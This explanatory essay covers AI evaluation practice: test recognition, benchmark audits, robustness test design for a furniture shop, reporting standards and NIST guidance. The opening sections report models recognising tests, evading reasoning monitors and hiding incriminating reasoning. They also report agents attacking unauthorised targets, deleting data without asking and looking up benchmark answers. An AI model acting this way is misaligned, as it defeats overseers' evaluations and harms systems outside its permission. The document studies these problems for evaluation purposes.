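Evaluators usually check whether a model recognises that it is being tested by having a second model read its reasoning. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report accompanying that model, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Thinking read the reasoning. OpenAI gave it a note on each test explaining which parts were artificial, so that it could distinguish spotting the planted trap from a passing remark that this must be an evaluation. OpenAI also counted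 the cases in which the tested model seemed to act on its suspicion in a way that undermined the test. It acknowledges that this judgement requires interpreting the reasoning and doesn't prove that the suspicion caused the behaviour.

This method only detects what the model writes down. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Researchers can instead look in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so. In its summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, remio reports that the model had unstated suspicions of being tested in 29% of sessions.

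A drop in how often a model's output mentions being tested is therefore hard to interpret. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found such mentions in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model may have recognized fewer tests, or it may have mentioned them less often.

The evidence on OpenAI's newest model is more worrying. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, takes this to mean that future versions will always recognize an evaluation unless OpenAI changes course. That is a guess about a trend, but test recognition does matter more when the monitor is also easier to evade.

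### What recognition does to a safety score

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that gives an agent a very hard or impossible security task, with a planted system nearby that it has no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But OpenAI also found much more metagaming on this test than in a simulation of its own staff's coding tasks, and GPT-6 Astra's metagaming was largely about whether the task was impossible on purpose. The 0% is therefore stronger evidence of how the model behaves on this test than of how it would behave on a real job that doesn't look like a test.

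Another test in the same system card supports this caution. The UK AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, it attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs.

These bad results are also ambiguous because the model may have recognized the simulation. GPT-6 Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only targets that it had correctly identified as fake, the 60 runs are weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. The institute couldn't tell whether this had happened and was running further experiments.

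A tester can estimate how much a model's recognition that it is being tested would have to affect its behaviour to change a conclusion. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its staff's use of its coding agent, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new last step with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 runs for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra showed signs of recognizing an evaluation in 9.6% of runs, and Sol in 2.8%.

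If recognition had prevented serious misbehaviour in 1% of those runs, GPT-6 Astra would have had about 52 more cases and GPT-5.6 Sol about 15 more, for totals of 86 and 88, and GPT-6 Astra's advantage would disappear. However, 1% is about 16 times GPT-6 Astra's overall rate of serious flags, so its suspicion of a test would have to occur mainly in runs where it would otherwise have misbehaved. OpenAI also compared the models on only those tasks where neither model's output mentioned a possible test, and GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Unstated suspicion could still distort the comparison, but it would have to be common or strongly concentrated in runs where the model would otherwise have misbehaved.

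The best remedy is to make tests harder to tell from ordinary use. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Anthropic drew this lesson from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception, according to Apollo, might have been partly due to the model recognizing that it was being tested. One way to make tests more realistic is to reuse real tasks, as OpenAI does. To measure how realistic its simulations were, OpenAI showed a judge model the real and simulated continuations of a task and asked which was real. The judge chose GPT-6 Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. A stronger model might notice clues that the judge missed.

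### A short audit

A tester who suspects leaks or grader errors can check a score by reading a random sample of 50 passes and 50 failures. Both are necessary. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that a model had often failed, so it was bound to find mostly faults that lower scores, whereas a search for shortcuts finds only faults that raise them.

Suppose an agent scores 80% on a large coding benchmark. Reviewers read the 100 runs without knowing which ones passed, and find the following:

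- Among the 50 passes, four repairs are incomplete, and the tests were too weak to notice. In six others, the agent looked up the published fix. The tester reruns those six with the internet blocked, and the agent solves four of them on its own. That leaves 4 + 2 = 6 undeserved passes, or 12%.
- Among the 50 failures, ten repairs are correct, but the tests demanded a detail that the task hadn't mentioned. That is 20%.

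If *s* is the original score, *a* the share of undeserved passes and *b* the share of undeserved failures, then

corrected score = *s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b*

which here gives 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 74.4%.

The rerun makes a large difference. Had the tester counted all six lookups as failures, the corrected score would have been 68%. By that rule, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32% on SWE-bench Pro, rather than the 73.0% it achieved with the routes closed. (Agents also fail by chance, so it is better to rerun each task several times.)

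The corrected score has its own standard error, which comes from reading only a sample:

SE = √(*s*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/50 + (1 − *s*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/50)

The standard error is 3.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 82% and includes the original 80%. An audit of this size is enough to discover that a benchmark has weak tests or a way to access the answers, but it gives only a rough estimate of the true score. Most of the uncertainty comes from the passes, because they make up four fifths of the runs. Reading 200 passes instead of 50 would reduce the standard error to 2.2 points.

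A tester who wants to compare two models has to audit both. An overly strict test may lower both scores by about the same amount, but access to the answers may raise one score more than the other. On SWE-bench Pro, such access raised Opus 4.8's score by 14 points and Opus 4.6's by less than one, so a correction based on either model's logs would have been badly wrong for the other.

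## Reporting a robustness test and judging a published score

Few testers can run every possible check, so it helps to start from the decision the test has to support. Suppose a furniture shop in Miami wants a model to answer customers' questions about deliveries, returns and repairs. The shop has shortlisted two models, and 40% of its customers write in Spanish.

### The test plan

The shop picks 500 questions at random from last year's messages, and its staff write the answer key. They then read 200 other messages to see how customers actually write, and choose eight settings. The first is the published setting, a clean English question with the prompt and sampling values that the model's developer recommends. Each of the others changes one thing:

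- The message has typing errors.
- The message is only a few keywords ("sofa leg broken refund").
- The customer tells a long story before getting to the question.
- The message has no punctuation, like dictated text.
- The message is in Spanish.
- The shop's own, longer system message replaces the recommended one.
- The shop's policy documents, which go to the model with each question, come in a different order.

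The first five change the customer's message rather than the harness, but each applies to all 500 items, so the shop can treat them as settings too. A program can add typing errors and remove punctuation. The keywords, stories and translations make 1,500 rewrites, and a bilingual employee has to check that each still has the same answer, which takes 25 hours at a minute each. The plan doesn't cover combinations, such as a Spanish message full of typing errors. Covering them all could take up to 128 (2⁷) settings.

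Before running anything, the shop sets a minimum score. Say that a reply from staff costs $4, a reply from a model costs $0.10, and a wrong reply costs $30 on average in refunds and lost business. If staff never make mistakes, a model that is right with probability *p* saves money when

0.10 + 30(1 − *p*) < 4

which requires *p* to be above 87%. The shop applies this minimum to every setting, because below it staff would serve those customers more cheaply. To allow for chance error, it requires a measured score of at least 90%. A model with a true score of 87% has only about a 2% chance of reaching 90% in one run of 500 items.

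The shop should write down the minimum before it runs the test, because after seeing the results it's easy to find a reason why a failed setting shouldn't count. NAAIMES (the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) recommends preregistration, in which evaluators review and approve the planned experiments and a draft of the report before they get access to the model. If the shop wants to improve the prompt for each model, it has to use questions that aren't in the final test. NAAIMES considers tuning on the final test items one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

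The full test runs 500 items in eight settings, five times each, for a total of 20,000 calls per model. At $0.10 per call, that is $2,000 per model, plus the cost of grading. A trial with ten questions per setting takes 80 calls and should reveal a broken template or an unreadable answer format before the shop pays for the full test.

### Two ways to cut the cost

The shop could run the published setting five times and the other seven once each, which takes 6,000 calls. It would then know pass^5 only for clean English questions, and would miss a model that answers consistently in English but erratically in Spanish. The error bars in the other settings would also widen, mostly for erratic models.

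Or it could keep all the settings and runs but use only 150 random questions, which also takes 6,000 calls. All the error bars would be about 1.8 times as wide (√(500/150)), and rare topics would have very few questions. If 2% of customers ask about product recalls, the expected number of recall questions would fall from ten to three. Choosing the 150 most informative questions instead is risky because a subset that works in one setting may not work in others.

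The first method suits this shop better because it keeps all 500 questions in Spanish, where the models are most likely to differ. Also running the Spanish setting five times would bring the total to 8,000 calls.

### Choosing between two models

Suppose the shop pays for the full test and gets these results:

| Model | Published setting | Mean of eight settings | Worst setting | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
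| A | 95% | 91% | 76% (Spanish) | 85% |
| B | 93% | 92% | 91% (Spanish) | 71% |

Here pass^5 is the share of the 4,000 combinations of question and setting in which all five replies were right.

Model A has the higher published-setting score, and it scored at least 91% in every English setting, but it fails the minimum in Spanish. Model B passes everywhere. The means are nearly equal because Spanish is one of eight settings, although it makes up 40% of the shop's messages. If the English messages are spread evenly over the seven English settings, A would answer 86.3% of all messages correctly and B 91.7%. The average costs per message would be:

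| Who answers | Cost per message |
|---|---|
| Staff answer everything | $4.00 |
| Model A answers everything | $4.21 |
| Model A answers in English, staff in Spanish | $2.89 |
| Model B answers everything | $2.59 |

The shop should choose B. Using A for everything would cost more than using no model. B's weakness is its pass^5. In 29% of the combinations, at least one of the five replies was wrong, so two customers with the same question may get contradictory answers. The shop can accept this because most customers ask only once.

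If A's pass^5 without the Spanish setting were 88% and B's were 72%, an insurer whose staff look up claims rules in English would choose A, because two people with the same claim should get the same decision. The shop's choice also depends on how many of its customers write in Spanish. If fewer than 20% did, it would be cheaper to use A for English and staff for Spanish, provided that A's one-point average lead in English is real.

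### What to publish and what to ask

Someone who wants to repeat the shop's test needs more than the table of results. Each item that testers should publish also suggests a question about other people's scores:

| What testers should publish | What to ask about a published score |
|---|---|
| The decision or claim behind the test, and any minimum set in advance | Does the test measure the skill that matters here? |
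| Exact model version, provider, date, reasoning effort and safeguards | Is this the version on sale, at an affordable effort level? |
| Source, number and version of the items, and any left out | Could the model have trained on them? |
| Full prompts, temperature, token limits, tools, scaffold and machine | Did every model get the same setting, and is it a realistic one? |
| Answer-extraction code, or the judge's version and prompt | Who or what decided that an answer was right, and did people check? |
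| Number of runs per item and how the testers combined them | Is this the average try or the best of several? |
| Refusals, errors and unreadable replies | Do they count as wrong, or did the testers drop them? |
| Error bars and the method behind them | Is the lead larger than chance, and for agents larger than 3 points? |
| Every setting and model version tried | Did the developer publish only its best result? |
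| Results for each item, with logs | Can an outsider rescore the answers? |

The logs should cover the judge as well as the tested model. NAAIMES also recommends labelling each run as a debugging, development or final run, so nobody later mistakes a trial for a result.

Some leaderboards already publish much of this information. Artificial Analysis lists the number of items and repeats, the scoring rule and the weight for each of the nine tests in its index. AA-Briefcase, for example, has 91 tasks, is run only once and makes up 15% of the index. Five of the tests, with 60% of the total weight, are private. This makes them harder to train on but prevents outsiders from rerunning them.

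### The questions applied to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite

When Google released Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in March 2026, it described its evaluation methods in *Model Evaluation* (2026). The general statement at the top of that document answers several of the questions. Google tested `gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview` through its own API. Unless noted otherwise, each score comes from single attempts, with no majority voting or choosing the best of several tries.

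Other answers are less complete. Google used "high thinking" and the default sampling settings. A shop that turns the thinking down to save money may not get the same scores, and anyone who repeats the test later has to find out what the defaults were in March. Google also reports averaging over "multiple trials for smaller benchmarks" but doesn't give the number of trials, which a reader would need to estimate the run-to-run error. Such a score corresponds to the published-setting column in the shop's table. It doesn't show the score at the worst setting or pass^5.

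Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* model card compares the model's safety with that of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Its table gives each result only as a percentage change, such as −1.18% for text safety and −21.7% for image-to-text safety. Without the original scores and the number of prompts, a reader can't tell whether the 1.18% change is larger than chance alone would produce.

Google's disclosures are good enough to put the model on a shortlist, but the shop would still have to run its own test.

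### Every Eval Ever

Even complete disclosures are hard to compare when every developer uses a different layout. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format and a public database of results. Each record lists who ran the evaluation, which model they used, how they accessed it, the generation settings and the scores. It also states whether higher scores are better, since 0.31 is a good result on some toxicity measures but a poor one on a coding test. An optional file holds the prompt, reply and score for each item.

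Programs convert logs from lm-eval, HELM and Inspect into the format. By May 4, 2026, the database had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, collected from 31 formats.

The database keeps conflicting results side by side. It can hold both of LLaMA-65B's very different MMLU scores as valid records, for example, and the details in each record help explain the gap. The item-level files can also expose faults. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the scores item by item with the official ones. On one reasoning benchmark, the Pythia model's official replies were empty and scored zero, while the new run produced real replies with low scores. On another, the two runs used different questions because the row order in the source data had changed.

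Even in a common format, 98% of the results have the platform that ran the model missing or marked as unknown. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a tool that flags such gaps in the database. They found that 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic field needed to repeat the test, usually the temperature or the token limit. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' records had none of the basic fields filled in, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders'. Some of these gaps may come from the way contributors collected the data. A record copied from a chart, for example, won't include a temperature that the developer gave in a separate document.

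Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. When several organizations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases (94 of 181). Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold ignores chance error, so not all of these differences are real disagreements.

### NIST's guidance

In January 2026, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is for technical staff at companies that build or use AI, and for independent evaluators. NAAIMES based its own best-practice document on the draft.

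The draft gives evaluators a common procedure, but it focuses on what models can do rather than how dependably they do it. The Princeton team behind the 12 reliability measures objected to this focus in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision, but the team wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement because a single run can't measure consistency. The team also asks for tests with reworded prompts and simulated faults, and for reports that state whether people will check the agent's work.

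The team also warns that an error in the answer key can make an agent look overconfident, because a confident, correct answer is marked wrong. When it removed tasks with grading errors from tau-bench, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

AI 800-3, published in February, covers the statistics. Its main distinction is between benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy, its performance on all questions of that kind. The shop needs to know generalized accuracy, because next year's customers will ask different questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

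To estimate generalized accuracy more precisely, NIST uses generalized linear mixed models. In their simplest form,

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the item

where *p* is the chance of a right answer. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population, so it can estimate how a model would do on new items. It also separates differences between items from inconsistency on the same item. For example, the tested models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but they were more consistent on individual questions about tables than on questions about logical fallacies.

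The extra precision depends on assumptions that may not hold, although the method offers some ways to check them. The method also can't make up for missing data. If every run used clean English questions, no statistical model can estimate how the shop's Spanish-speaking customers would fare.

In August, NIST released another draft, AI 200-2, for organizations that want to build their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for developing a test around an organization's objectives, which is closer to what the shop is doing.

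### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

An evaluator who sends secret questions through a developer's API has to trust the developer not to keep and train on them. The developer could instead hand over the model's weights, but few would. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a test of a Gemini model in which neither side saw the other's secrets.

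The test ran in an enclave, a part of a computer whose processor encrypts everything in memory so that even the cloud company can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. One side starts the enclave. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of all the software in it, using a secret that the manufacturer built in.
2. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches software they trust.
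3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both over encrypted connections. Code runs only if both sides approve it. Either side may hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts can use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
4. The evaluator receives the overall results, and the enclave shuts down.

AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the same model on its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the main software, Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, used only the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of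 a public biology dataset.

The method greatly reduces the need to trust the developer, but it still requires some trust. Trask and colleagues explain that the protection fails if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude against a user. In the pilot, Google ran the cloud and owned the model, so the evaluators depended more on the chip manufacturers than they would have if another company had run the cloud.

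Secrecy also doesn't improve the quality of the test. A broken prompt or a wrong answer key still gives a wrong score inside an enclave, and outsiders are less likely to notice because they can't read the logs. Secrecy doesn't ensure that customers get the model that was tested either, which was the problem with Llama 4 Maverick.

### Cost, arbitrary choices and training on the test

A robustness test can cost more than it saves. For the shop, choosing B over A saves about $1.60 per message, so $4,000 worth of calls pays for itself after roughly 2,500 messages. A shop with 300 messages a year shouldn't run the full test, but it could ask each model 100 questions, once in clean English and once in Spanish, for $20 per model. The 15-point gap between A and B in Spanish would still be about three standard errors. NAAIMES leaves open which steps evaluators with little money should prioritise.

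Sharing results from public benchmarks can save much more. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that reproducing the results in the Every Eval Ever database would cost up to $370,000, not counting agents, reasoning models or repeated runs.

The choice of variations is partly arbitrary, and it can decide the result. If the shop had left out Spanish, A would have had the higher mean and the higher pass^5. But testing in only one setting is also a choice, and testers usually don't have to defend it. The shop can defend its list because it comes from real messages. If the shop publishes the score for each setting, a company with different customers can apply its own weights. Worst-setting scores are harder to reuse because they depend on how many settings the tester tried.

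The third objection, that developers will train on any published test, holds for the questions but less so for the variations. Training a model on the shop's 500 answers raises its score without making it more useful to other companies, while training it to cope with typing errors in general improves the product. Testers can therefore publish their methods and types of variation but keep the questions private. The shop can also replace its questions every year, since its customers keep writing new ones.

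Public benchmarks have no such supply, so they need hidden questions and someone trustworthy to run them. NIST has started a program called AITE to test models on data they haven't seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it will begin with models that handle both images and text.
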